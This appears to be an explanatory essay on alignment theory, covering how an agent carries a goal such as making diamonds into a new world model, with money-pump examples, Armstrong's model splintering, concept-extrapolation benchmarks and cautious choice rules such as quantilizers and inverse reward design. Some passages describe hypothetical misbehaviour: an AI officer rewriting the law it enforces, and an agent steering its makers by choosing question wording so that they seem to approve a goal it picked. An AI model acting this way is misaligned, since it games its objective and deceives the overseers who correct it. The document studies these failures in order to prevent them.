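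### A crystal whose price changes

Translation protects the agent only while φ stays the same. Suppose φ gives a weight of 0.9 to translating an unfamiliar crystal as 1 kg of diamond, and 0.1 to translating it as worthless material. The agent will give a trader up to 0.9 kg of ordinary diamond for the crystal. If the agent then repeats the search that produced φ and reaches a different local optimum, where diamond has a weight of only 0.1, the trader can get the crystal back for 0.1 kg.

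The agent has lost 0.8 kg of ordinary diamond, which counts in full under both translations. If a later search restores the first translation, the trader can do the same again, and after ten such cycles the agent will have lost 8 kg.

The obvious objection is that an agent that expected φ to change would never buy the crystal. It would foresee paying 0.9 kg for something that it would soon sell for 0.1 kg. If it thought the change had a probability of q, and that it would sell the crystal only after a change, it would pay at most

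0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q.

At q = 1/2, that is 0.5 kg. The objection is correct about this trade if the agent can predict how its translation will change. *Money-Pump Arguments* also holds an agent's preferences fixed throughout a decision problem, so a loss caused by a change in preferences doesn't show that the preferences at any one time are irrational.

But foresight doesn't protect the agent if it already owns the crystal. Suppose it is sure that φ will change and that it will then sell the crystal for 0.1 kg. Today, it values the crystal at 0.9 kg but would accept 0.2 kg, because that is more than it expects to get tomorrow. Or it would pay someone up to 0.8 kg to lock the crystal away from its future self, whereas an agent with a fixed φ would pay nothing for this.

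*Beyond Uncertainty*, by Steele and Stefánsson, discusses this kind of payment in cases of growing awareness, where a person expects to discover possibilities that they can't yet describe. Someone who expects such a discovery to reverse a preference may pay to limit their future options. Steele and Stefánsson accept that this can be reasonable, as when a man with small children has a vasectomy because he expects to forget how hard the sleepless nights were. They think it is probably irrational if the future self differs only in being more aware, because the person is then paying to act on less information.

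A proposed principle called Awareness Reflection applies when you expect only to become more aware. It says that your present confidence in a claim should equal the average of the confidence levels you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each is. The principle is defended with a Dutch book, which can be adapted to the crystal by treating the weight given to the crystal as the probability that the makers would accept it as diamond.

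Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that it will soon revise this probability to 0.5, but also thinks that, even if it does, the right figure will be 0.8. A trader sells it three tickets:

| Ticket | Price | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| The revision happens and the makers accept the crystal | 0.40 | 1 |
| The revision does not happen | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| The revision happens | 0.15 | 0.3 |

All three prices are fair by the agent's present probabilities, and they add up to 0.95. If the revision doesn't happen, the agent gets 0.8, a loss of 0.15. If it does happen, the agent gets 0.3 from the last ticket, and the trader pays it 0.5, now a fair price, for a bet that the makers will accept the crystal. That bet cancels the agent's first ticket, so the agent again receives 0.8 in total and loses 0.15.

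Philosophers disagree about what such Dutch books prove. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla 2016) denies that, in general, people who violate the corresponding principle for beliefs face a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Christensen's case of a man who has taken a drug that will soon convince him he can fly. He shouldn't become more confident now that he can fly just because he expects to believe it later.

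Steele and Stefánsson exclude such cases from their principle, and a new φ from a random restart seems to be one of these cases. The agent has learned nothing about the crystal, so it has no reason to defer to the new value. If φ changes instead because the makers have explained what they meant, it is sensible for the agent to defer to the new value, and its present weight should already allow for what they might say.

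Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose a stricter rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities when someone becomes aware of new possibilities. Under this rule, someone who thinks rain is twice as likely as snow should still think so after hearing of hail for the first time. A similar rule for φ would keep the translations of familiar states fixed when the agent learned a new model. The trader then couldn't profit from a change in the crystal's value, as long as the crystal was already familiar. But Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that the rule doesn't fully determine the new probabilities, such as how likely hail is. Similarly, the rule for φ could still leave the translation of new states unstable.

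Keeping the old proportions can also be a mistake. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that rule out states a person had thought possible. An agent that couldn't rule out such states might keep betting on permanent carbon. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality, partly because growing awareness blurs the boundary between old and new commitments.

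In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) describes a two-stage process in which a person first revises the set of possibilities, then extends their beliefs to it. The agent's equivalent of the first stage is deciding which old states match the new ones, and this decision can change the crystal's price. A rule that covers only probabilities would apply after that decision, too late to prevent the change.

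The simplest fix is to compute φ once and freeze it. This stops the cycle but preserves any mistakes, and the agent will need another translation when it replaces the new model. Starting every search from the same point would give the same φ for the same pair of models, but a slight change in either model could still lead to a different optimum. Averaging the results of many searches would be steadier, but the crystal might then have a constant value of 0.5 even if neither translation gave it that value.

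The agent could instead keep changing φ but trade more cautiously. If it bought the crystal only for 0.1 kg or less and sold it only for 0.9 kg or more, switching between the two translations could never make it buy high and sell low. But it would have to refuse every offer in between, including some that its makers would want it to accept.

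## When the old goal has several readings in the new model

The agent that bought the crystal for 0.9 kg of diamond and sold it for 0.1 kg used two translations of the same goal, and the old model did not favour either. Freezing one translation would have stopped the losses but hidden the goal's ambiguity. In 2020, Armstrong described this problem as model splintering. A concept that is clear in one model splinters when a better model divides it into several, and a goal that relies on the concept may then have conflicting readings.

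### Red cubes and blue eggs

Armstrong borrows an example from Yudkowsky. "Rubes" are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and do not glow in the dark. "Bleggs" are furry blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow in the dark. Suppose an agent's old model describes these objects only by colour and texture, and its goal is to have as many red objects as possible. Its new model adds their shape and whether they glow.

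Armstrong writes the old goal as a reward function, R, which plays the same role as U0. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the new model such that

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every new environment e* that the map q translates into an old one. A refactoring is therefore a reading of the old goal, and it can give any value to environments that q doesn't cover.

Counting red objects in the new model is a refactoring. So is counting smooth objects, because the old model covers only rubes and bleggs, and among those the red objects are exactly the smooth ones. An agent could also score objects separately for being red, smooth, cubic and dark, as long as the four scores add up to 1, and some can be negative. One of Armstrong's rules gives an object 1 point for being a cube, half a point for being smooth, half a point for staying dark, and minus 1 point for being red. Under this rule, every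 rube still gets 1 point and every blegg gets 0.

| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Armstrong's mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Furry red cube that stays dark | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Smooth blue cube that stays dark | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that maximised the mixed rule could double its score by painting its rubes blue. But Armstrong points out that the rule does no harm if the agent can see only an object's colour and has to infer the rest. When it sees a red object, it concludes that the object is almost certainly a smooth cube that doesn't glow, and gives it 1 point. A bad reading can work well as long as the features stay correlated.

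A more detailed model doesn't always splinter the goal. Suppose the new model distinguishes red from reddish purple, and blue from bluish purple. If every rube is red or reddish purple and every blegg is blue or bluish purple, the agent can count both reddish colours as red, and the readings of the goal still agree on every object it might meet.

### What makes a reading natural

"Count the red objects, except for this one" is also a refactoring if the old model didn't include the excepted object. If such readings were allowed, every change of model would splinter every goal. Even keeping the training objects on the table for a few more seconds would splinter the goal, since a reading could make an exception for those seconds. Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings.

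*Model splintering formalism*, a short technical companion to Armstrong's proposal, requires a natural refactoring to have "some naturalness or simplicity properties". A change of model splinters the goal if it leaves several natural refactorings or none, as when the goal is to please a God that the new model leaves out. In his fuller account, Armstrong requires a natural refactoring to approximately match the old goal on old cases and to be simply defined from the features of the new model. He admits that "simply" and "approximately" are vague, and suggests replacing the definition with degrees of naturalness and splintering.

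What happens to the diamond maker depends on the meaning of "carbon". Carbon-14 behaves chemically like other carbon but decays, so "carbon" could mean anything with carbon's chemistry (the chemical reading) or only stable carbon (the stable reading).

Which of these readings is simpler depends on the model's vocabulary. If the model describes atoms by their protons and neutrons, the chemical reading needs only the condition of six protons, while the stable reading also needs six or seven neutrons. But if the model first sorts atoms into stable and radioactive ones, as a radiation safety handbook might, the stable reading is barely longer than the chemical one. Armstrong notes a similar problem with temperature, where it matters a lot whether a new feature is the temperature itself or the distance from a standard temperature.

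The meaning of "approximately" matters just as much. If q sends carbon-14 to carbon, only the chemical reading matches the old goal exactly, so someone who insists on exact agreement will find one reading and conclude that the goal is intact. But carbon-14 is so rare that for 100 kg of diamond made from the carbon in living things, the two readings differ by only about a tenth of a microgram, and anyone who tolerates an error of one microgram will find both.

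Choosing the simplest reading can also rule out the right one. One reader of Armstrong's account imagined a rube factory whose manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The sorting robot should leave them alone, even though this requires an exception for two particular objects.

### The choice inside a fixed translation

An anchored agent that scores by translation may seem to avoid splintering, because if φ sends every new state to exactly one old state, φ can serve as the map q. The old goal then has only one exact refactoring, which gives each new state the utility of its translation.

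The choice of φ already determines which reading of the old goal the agent uses. A φ based on colour translates a furry red cube as a rube, while one based on texture translates it as a blegg. Both translate ordinary rubes and bleggs correctly, and neither changes the old scorer. Similarly, whoever decided that φ should translate carbon-14 as carbon chose the chemical reading, perhaps without realising there was another.

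With de Blanc's method, nobody makes this decision, and the result can be a compromise that matches neither reading, such as counting a furry red cube as half a rube. Scoring by replay doesn't settle on any reading of the new states, because it never uses them.

The reading built into φ may be a good one, but the agent cannot signal that the goal was ambiguous. U0 returns 60 for a batch containing 60 kg of carbon-14, the same as for 60 kg of ordinary carbon. An agent that kept both readings would see, before it acted, that they give the batch different values.

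### How an agent could detect the disagreement

*Reward splintering for AI design* outlines a way to do this. The agent collects candidate readings and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit its labelled examples. It then compares the value it could get by pursuing each reading separately with the value it could get from one plan that has to serve them all. If wᵢ is the weight of reading i and Vᵢ(π) is the expected value of plan π under that reading, the comparison can take the form

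Σᵢ wᵢ maxπ Vᵢ(π) − maxπ Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ(π).

This gap is never negative, and the agent treats the goal as splintered when it exceeds some threshold.

Suppose the diamond maker cares about the next year and can make either 100 kg of ordinary diamond or 120 kg of carbon-14 diamond. Decay hardly matters over a year. The best plan for the chemical reading scores 120 and the best plan for the stable reading scores 100, so with equal weights the average is 110. Ordinary diamond scores 100 under both readings, while carbon-14 diamond scores 120 and 0, an average of 60. The best single plan is therefore ordinary diamond, and the gap between its score and 110 is 10. If the agent then finds a way to make 130 kg of ordinary diamond, that plan is best under both readings and the gap falls to zero, even though the readings still disagree about carbon-14.

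*Reward splintering for AI design* also considers an AI that serves customers, who click a button afterwards to show whether they were happy or disappointed. The AI is rewarded for happy clicks. Later, it starts to notice smiles, and finds that nearly everyone who clicked "happy" was smiling. Its goal could be clicks or smiles, but the same behaviour produces both. The two readings give different rewards only when the AI meets smiling customers who leave without clicking and bored ones who click at random.

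An agent's own actions can also separate the readings. An AI police officer might learn to enforce the law while it has no influence over what the law is. Once it becomes powerful enough to change the law, it could "enforce" a law that it had rewritten to make enforcement easy. Similarly, once the diamond maker learns to alter nuclei, it can fill the world with kinds of carbon that used to be rare.

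Armstrong wants the agent to compare each new model with its original training situation, because a series of harmless changes can hide a splintering. Suppose every red object in training was a cube, every blue one was an egg, and the agent's model contained only colour. The agent then moves to a wider world where colour and shape vary independently, but it still notices only colour. The natural way to extend its goal is to count red objects. When it later learns about shape, its latest goal is clearly about colour, so it has no reason to doubt it. But if it returns to the training situation with its new model, it will see that the original goal could have been about red objects or cubes.

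The diamond maker could lose track of its goal in the same way. Suppose its designers approve some mined stones as diamonds. While it still has the old model, it starts pressing diamonds from any carbon it can get, including irradiated reactor graphite. By the time it learns about isotopes, it has been counting diamonds that contain carbon-14 for years. Its recent practice supports the chemical reading, although the mined stones leave the question open.

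To make this comparison, the agent must be able to re-examine the training situation. It can't tell from a logbook entry that reads "carbon, 2 grams" which isotopes a stone contained. The makers would need to keep the stones themselves, or measurements detailed enough to reinterpret using a future model.

### Experiments on concept extrapolation

Armstrong calls the remedy concept extrapolation, extending a concept sensibly from one model to another. The agent first generates the plausible readings, then must choose among them or find a compromise. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he warns that physics may make this look too easy. After relativity, physicists could still recognise the old concepts of mass and energy in the new ones. But temperature now has at least two meanings: the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and the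 feeling of being hot or cold.

By then he had a mathematical theory of these transitions, but it was so general that he could easily construct examples where extrapolation worked and examples where it failed. He told AXRP that how easily human values can be extended is more a question for experiments than for theory.

One benchmark from his group uses pictures of people. In training, every picture of a smiling person has the word "happy" written on it, and every picture of an unsmiling person has "sad". The system then gets pictures in which the word and the expression don't match, and it has to generate more than one candidate for what the labels meant, such as the expression or the word.

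In a simpler task, each training picture shows two handwritten digits, one above the other, which are either both zeros or both ones. People see two possible features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also rely on the upper left curve of the top zero or any of hundreds of other fragments, and the labels don't favour any of these features. Armstrong's group found that unlabelled pictures help. If many of them show a zero above a one, the system can learn that the top and bottom digits vary separately. If they instead combined the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it would learn to separate those halves.

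The diamond maker's new model plays the same role as the unlabelled pictures. It shows that carbon's chemistry and its permanence don't always occur together, so the agent knows which two readings to consider but not which one the makers would want.

CoinRun, a simple platform game, tests the same ability in an agent that acts. The player has to reach a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin is elsewhere, agents trained this way tend to ignore it and run to the right-hand end. In 2023, Armstrong and his colleagues reported that an agent using concept extrapolation could overcome this problem without new information about rewards.

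This is evidence that an agent can recover the intended reading of a goal that its training left ambiguous. But people had already identified the two main readings of CoinRun, and the game offers few others as simple. The agent also sees the same kind of image before and after the coin moves, and the classifiers see pixels throughout. The diamond maker exchanges indivisible atoms for nuclei and electrons, but none of these tasks replaces a model's basic objects in this way.

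### Unfamiliar inputs and a changed model

A commenter on Armstrong's original proposal objected that it combined two different events. Suppose a classifier trains on pictures of black cats and white dogs and learns to tell them apart by colour. It will then misclassify a white cat because the input is unfamiliar, even though its model hasn't changed. Splintering in the stricter sense happens when a learning system changes its own model.

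The commenter thought the two events called for different precautions. Designers can deal with unfamiliar inputs by controlling the agent's surroundings or making it detect when they no longer resemble those it was trained in. They can deal with changes of model by designing the learning system so that dangerous changes are less likely. He also suggested tying the goal to sensor readings and motor commands, which keep their meaning when the model changes. But this brings back the problem of the agent that shows its own camera pictures of diamonds.

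Armstrong replied that lessons from one event might apply to the other. He was mainly interested in what an agent could do by itself once it suspected a problem, preferably without anyone switching it off. The commenter agreed that the options at that stage might be much the same in either case. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong placed both events on a continuum from a car painted an unusual colour to a complete change of ontology.

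For the anchored agent, the objection is right about timing. An agent knows when it is about to adopt a new model, so its makers can require it to compare the goal's readings before it acts on that model, whereas an unfamiliar object can turn up at any moment. A change of model can also give the goal several readings without any unfamiliar input. When the diamond maker learns about isotopes, the stones in its storeroom stay the same, so an alarm triggered only by unfamiliar stones would not go off.

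### Why agreement with the old model cannot choose a reading

In a softer version of the anchoring proposal, the agent may adopt new concepts of value after they pass a test of agreement with the old ones. The agent scores plans in the old model until both models yield the same answers to questions of value, then permanently moves its goal to the new model.

If the questions concern only cases that the old model covers, every refactoring passes, because a refactoring must agree on those cases by definition. "Count red", "count smooth" and the mixed rule would all give correct answers to a million questions about rubes and bleggs. So would a rule that made an exception for one red cube the agent had not yet encountered.

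If the examiner asks about new cases instead, such as a furry red cube, φ must translate them before the old model can evaluate them. If φ translates by colour, "count red" passes and "count smooth" fails. The agent can then move its goal to the new model only if it keeps the reading that φ already uses, so the move hardly changes its behaviour.

The test is still useful as a filter. It will catch a reading that gets familiar stones wrong and may catch a programming error. But choosing among the readings that pass takes information that the old model doesn't contain. Machine learning researchers call a similar limitation underspecification, where many models fit the training data about equally well but make different predictions on new data.

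### Labelled examples and the makers' purposes

Labels on new cases are the most direct source of such information. If the makers say that a furry red cube counts, they rule out "count smooth". But with colour, texture, shape and glow, there are 16 types of object, and training covers only two. Each of the other 14 may count or not, which leaves 2¹⁴, or 16,384, yes-or-no rules that fit the training data. Adding the metal inside the object raises the number to more than a billion. Each label on a new type of object halves the number of rules, so the makers would have to label every type unless they also preferred simple rules.

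The simplest rule that fits the labels may be the wrong one. Armstrong's example is an AI trained on videos of happy people. The goal "make videos of happy people" fits this training perfectly, so "make people happy" can never fit it better. He believes that an agent with a good model of the world should still find the intended goal easily, because people's happiness explains the videos far better than share prices or the moons of Jupiter would. If so, a few extra labels might be enough to select that goal. He told AXRP that he had not proved this.

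The agent might also study what its earlier self did and infer what goal that behaviour served, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that an observer who ignores the concepts another agent was using can make systematic mistakes about its values. The paper proposes inferring the concepts and the values together, and it reports that people also take an agent's concepts into account when they interpret its behaviour.

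The diamond maker's past shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose its earlier self chose ten times between equal weights of ordinary and carbon-14 diamond. The two looked the same to it, so it chose at random and took the carbon-14 five times. An observer who assumes that it knew about isotopes might expect an agent with the stable reading to take the ordinary diamond 95% of the time, and an agent with the chemical reading to take it half the time. On these assumptions, the ten choices favour the chemical reading by about 4,000 to 1.

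If the observer follows Rane and colleagues and allows for what the earlier self could represent, the earlier self's choices are no longer evidence for either reading, because an agent that couldn't distinguish the lots would choose at random under both. Even the best possible inference about the earlier self recovers only U0 on the old states, which the agent already had.

The makers' behaviour may be more informative, because they wanted diamonds for reasons they left out of U0. They probably cared about permanence if they sold the stones as heirlooms, but probably not if they made grit for grinding wheels that wore out within a month, although even then they might have objected to radioactive dust. *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends looking for such reasons when a concept splits. For instance, people value happiness mainly as an inner state, so when smiles no longer match feelings,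 the AI should go by the feelings.

Yudkowsky defends a related principle he calls "rescuing the utility function". He argues that, by default, learning what something is made of should not change how much anyone values it. People who enjoyed warmth before they knew that heat is the motion of molecules have no reason to stop enjoying it. For the diamond maker, this is a good reason not to give up on diamonds just because carbon atoms turned out to have parts. But the principle works best when the old concept has one obvious successor. It gives the agent a reason to keep valuing carbon but doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts.

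### Asking the makers

The makers can settle some of these questions if the agent asks. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests that the agent should ask the question that best distinguishes between readings that fit its examples well but are hard to satisfy together. For example, if it is choosing between 100 kg of ordinary diamond and 120 kg of radioactive carbon-14 diamond, it would be useful to ask about carbon-14 before carbon-13.

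An image classifier can show someone two pictures and ask which one they meant. An agent built to make diamonds would first have to teach people some nuclear physics, and a more advanced agent might have to explain a concept they have no word for, and in both cases their answer would depend on the explanation.

The makers' answer would also depend on the wording. They might say yes if asked whether they would like 20% more diamond, but no if asked whether they would accept radioactive stones. If the agent can predict both answers, it can in effect choose its own goal by choosing which question to ask, and the makers will appear to have approved that goal.

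*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes that people label sample questions as manipulative or honest, so that the agent can learn to prefer honest ones. The agent could also suggest more questions for people to label, but it would have to do this without manipulating them. One commenter suggested leaving the choice of questions to a separate part of the system that doesn't share the agent's other goals.

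These measures may work only for a time. A sufficiently capable agent could find two questions that both count as honest by every standard it has learned, yet know that they would lead to opposite answers. It could then learn nothing from its makers that it couldn't already predict, and would have to extend the goal by its own judgement. *Reward splintering for AI design* accepts this, but suggests extra caution at that stage.

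## Choosing cautiously when the readings disagree

An agent that can't settle the meaning of its goal by asking still has to act. It may know several readings of the old goal but not which one its makers meant. Conservative extrapolation extends the goal to new cases so that doubt about its meaning counts against a plan. Researchers have proposed several rules that could do this, and each gives the agent a different reason to hold back.

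### The lowest score under any reading

The most direct rule needs a list of readings. The agent scores each plan under every reading and judges the plan by its lowest score. If Vᵢ(π) is the expected value of plan π under reading i, the agent chooses the plan with the largest value of

minᵢ Vᵢ(π).

The diamond maker has 1,000 routes, 10 of which make dangerously radioactive diamond. One reading counts every kilogram, and another counts radioactive stones as 0. An ordinary route scores 100 under both readings, while a radioactive route scores 102 under the first and 0 under the second. The cautious agent compares routes by their lowest score, so it makes ordinary diamond, which is worth 100 to its makers. An agent that maximises U0 produces an outcome worth −500 to them.

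Averaging the readings would also work here, unless the agent was almost sure of the first one. If the second reading has a weight of w, a radioactive route averages 102(1 − w), which is more than 100 when w is below about 2%. The lowest-score rule ignores the weights. This protects the makers from an overconfident agent, but it also lets a silly reading block a good plan. A smooth minimum is a compromise:

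−(1/k) ln Σᵢ wᵢ e^(−k Vᵢ(π)).

The result is close to the average when k is small and close to the lowest score when k is large. With k = 0.05 and a weight of only 1% on the second reading, a radioactive route scores about 83, compared with a plain average of 101, so the agent still prefers ordinary diamond.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, used the lowest-score rule to make robots more careful. They observe that designers write a reward with a particular environment in mind, so the robot should treat the reward as evidence of what its designer wants and take that environment into account. They assume that the probability of a designer writing a given reward is proportional to e^(cG), where G is how well a robot pursuing that reward in the training environment would achieve what the designer really wants, and c measures the designer's skill. The robot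 then reasons backwards from the written reward to the possible true ones. If two possible true rewards differ only over something absent from the training environment, the robot can't tell from the written reward which is right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer wanted the robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the reward literally would drive through the lava if that was the shortest way. The cautious robot treated the value of lava as unknown and went around it.

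In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell's appearance. It still avoided the lava if its reward depended directly on those numbers. Every method did worse if a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could easily mistake lava for a target. An anchored agent has the same weakness if it translates states before comparing the readings, so it has to apply the readings to the new model's states.

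The rule also depends on where zero is set in each reading. If the makers added 1,000 points to every score under the second reading, an agent that used only that reading would choose the same route as before. But a radioactive route would now score 102 under the first reading and 1,000 under the second, while an ordinary one would score 100 and 1,100. The radioactive route's lowest score is higher, at 102 compared with 100, so an agent using both readings would make radioactive diamond. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure each reward against a common reference point. If that point is the robot's initial state, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. They got the best results with the average conditions in training, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

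They also found it safer to take the lowest score at each step than to take one minimum for the whole route. Suppose one batch of stones is worth 10 under the first reading and 0 under the second, and another batch is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second. Together they are worth 10 under either reading, but 0 if the agent takes the lowest score for each batch. The stricter method helped because the robot had only a limited sample of possible rewards. With a single minimum for the whole route, it needed one reward in the sample that penalized every kind of dangerous terrain.

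Caution doesn't help if none of the agent's readings gives the dangerous option a low score. Suppose the two readings are kilograms of carbon and kilograms of anything as hard as diamond. A radioactive route scores 102 under both, so the agent chooses it and gets a true reward of −500. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot has to consider at least a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

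A reading can also understate the danger. One reading treats radioactive stones as waste worth 0, although the makers value a batch of them at −500. If a new plan produced 200 kg of ordinary diamond and 102 kg of radioactive diamond, its lowest score would be 200. The agent would prefer it to every safe route, but its intended value would be −300.

### A penalty when familiar features come apart

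An agent may notice that a situation is strange without being able to list the readings. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019), Armstrong proposes an automatic penalty for situations in which the usual connotations of something people care about no longer hold. His examples include a race of willing slaves and the animal in Douglas Adams's fiction that invites diners to eat it. Armstrong sees no point in freeing the willing slaves once they exist, but he thinks it would be better never to create them, since robots without consciousness could do the work.

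The penalty applies only by default, and other preferences can outweigh it. Armstrong notes that the things sexuality used to connote no longer always go together, and that people might be happy with that after thinking about it.

He gives no formula there, but the rule could take the form

V(π) − λD(π),

where D(π) measures how unusual the plan's combination of features is and λ sets the severity of the penalty. Armstrong later suggested using the logarithm of a situation's probability under the original model. If D is the negative of that logarithm in base 2, a combination with one chance in a million loses about 20 points at λ = 1. The model must be able to describe the combination, so the diamond maker would have to re-examine its original stones using the new model. Stones with so much carbon-14 would then look very unusual, and any penalty above 2 points would make the agent prefer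 an ordinary route. But a radioactive route that yielded 10,000 kg could easily absorb a penalty of 20.

Armstrong considers this measure too restrictive if the agent applies it to every feature. Even the date would count against a plan, because anything the agent does after training happens at an unfamiliar time. The makers would have to list the features that are allowed to change, and every addition to the list would give the agent another way to go wrong.

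A commenter argued that the penalty was "more of a theorem than an axiom", because an agent that maximises an unreliable estimate tends to choose situations it has overrated. If it underrates a situation, it only misses an opportunity, so it should guess low when in doubt. Armstrong promised to consider this. When someone asked four years later whether he now agreed, he said he believed he did.

A simple calculation supports the commenter. Suppose the values of plans are normally distributed around 90 with a standard deviation of 10. The agent estimates a familiar plan at 110, with a typical error of 2, and an unfamiliar one at 120, with a typical error of 20. The best correction pulls both estimates towards 90, but the less reliable one much further, so the familiar plan ends up at about 109 and the unfamiliar one at 96. The commenter concluded that an agent that tracked probabilities this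 way would need no separate axiom.

That is right if the agent knows how large its errors are. But an anchored agent gets a single exact number from U0, with no indication of how far to trust it. An explicit penalty may help in that case, because the agent can apply it without knowing what is wrong with the stones, as long as it knows they are unusual.

### Sampling instead of maximising

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits the damage from a bad score without identifying the plans that the score misjudges. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it accidentally causes a crash.

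The quantilizer needs a base distribution, which is a way of choosing ordinary plans at random. It ranks these plans by score and samples from the top fraction, q. If a plan has a probability of p(π) in the base distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

p(π) / q

if it is in the top fraction, and never chooses it otherwise. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If ordinary plans cause some average amount of damage, the quantilizer causes at most 1/q times as much, however wrong the score is.

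On the 1,000 routes, a random choice loses 6 points on average compared with ordinary diamond. A quantilizer loses 6/q if q is at least 1%. The last column again adds 1,000 routes that produce nothing.

| Routes sampled | Average value, 1,000 routes | Average value, with 1,000 failures added |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | −500 | −200 |
| Top 10% | 40 | 70 |
| Top 50% | 88 | 94 |
| All | 94 | 47 |

On the original list, the quantilizer never beats a random choice, because the score only picks out the dangerous routes. When the failures are added to the list, sampling from the top half doubles the average value. It removes the failures and keeps all the good routes, so the dangerous ones remain rare.

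*explained simply quantilizers* suggests setting the percentage q by one's tolerance for risk, and describes the chance of extreme behaviour as minuscule. The chance is that small only if dangerous plans are much rarer than q. At q = 10%, one batch of diamond in ten would be dangerous. At q = 50%, one in 50 would be, but an agent that made 50 batches would still have a 64% chance of making at least one dangerous one.

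The quantilizer's advantage is that nobody has to recognise the danger. When the agent's readings were carbon and hardness, the lowest-score rule gave −500, but sampling from the top half would still give 88. But the quantilizer gives up much of the benefit of a better model. It almost never uses a brilliant new method that ordinary people would never try, because such a method has almost no probability in the base distribution. If the makers drew the base distribution from everything the new model allows, they would no longer have any reason to think a typical plan was safe.

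### Pessimism about the world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the lowest-score idea to an agent's beliefs about its environment. The agent has a set of possible world models and updates their probabilities as it learns. It takes the most probable models in order until their total probability exceeds β, then follows the policy with the largest value of

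min V_ν(π),

where the minimum runs over the models ν it has taken and V_ν(π) is the expected reward of policy π in model ν. If three models have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, an agent with β = 0.95 considers the first two and ignores the third.

Such an agent rarely tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world model and a possible mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It lets the mentor act if that reward exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero.

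Their main safety result is about unprecedented events. The designers choose a class of events of limited complexity and a suitable set of world models. For any event in that class, they can set β high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if they don't know how to describe it. Roughly, this works because the set includes a model that matches the true one until the event occurs and predicts terrible rewards afterwards. No evidence can rule out that model beforehand, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent takes it into account when choosing actions.

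Nobody could run this agent in a complex environment, because the calculation is intractable. The theorems also assume that the true environment is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the benefits, but they mention a 2003 finding by Gaskett that extreme pessimism does more harm than good.

Pessimism about the world doesn't help an anchored agent that already understands the world well. All its plausible models may agree that a route will produce 102 kg of radioactive diamond. U0 gives that result 102 points in each model, so the worst case is also 102. Cohen and Hutter's agent receives its rewards from the environment, so it can consider an environment where making radioactive stones earns nothing. The anchored agent calculates its own score using U0, so for pessimism to help, its makers would have to add uncertainty about the goal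 to its uncertainty about the world.

### Knowing when to be careful

Armstrong complains that an agent can't tell from q and β when it should be careful. A quantilizer with q = 10% is as cautious when choosing between two familiar diamond presses as when starting a nuclear reaction. He wants the agent to become conservative when its goal splinters, meaning that natural readings of the goal disagree, and very conservative when the goal splinters a lot.

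Of the 1,000 routes, the readings that count radioactive stones as 102 and 0 disagree about only 10. The agent could set those 10 aside and maximise the score over the rest. It would get 100, compared with 88 from sampling the top half. The lowest-score rule behaves in much the same way without a separate check for disagreement, because when all the readings agree, the lowest score is the same as the score each of them gives.

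But splintering can alert the agent only to dangers that its readings reveal. If its readings are carbon and hardness, they agree about all 1,000 routes, and an agent that dropped its caution whenever its readings agreed would pick a dangerous route. A fixed q is crude, but it limits the damage in this situation. It therefore seems wiser to let splintering raise the agent's caution above a fixed minimum than to let agreement remove the caution.

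### Stopping to ask

The agent could also stop and ask its makers which reading they meant. To detect splintering, it already compares how well it could do by pursuing each reading separately with how well it could do with one plan for all of them. The difference is also what it can expect to gain from an answer, so it should ask whenever that difference is greater than what it would lose by asking.

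This can lead the agent to ask far too rarely. Suppose it gives 99% weight to the reading that counts every kilogram and 1% to the one that counts radioactive stones as 0. The expected gain from asking is only about 1 kg. If the agent counts each question as a loss of 2 kg, it doesn't ask and takes a radioactive route. An answer would have saved its makers 600 points. The agent undervalues the question because neither reading counts radioactive stones as harmful. It could instead ask whenever the best plan differs between its readings, regardless of the expected gain, but then it would ask much more often.

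The agent also has to know whom to ask, and its definition of its makers may come from the old model. Suppose its instructions identify them by their faces, voices and a password, which had always gone together. Then the agent meets a stranger who knows the password and a maker who has forgotten it. "Maker" now has more than one reading, as "diamond" did, and the agent can't ask a maker which is right without first deciding who the makers are.

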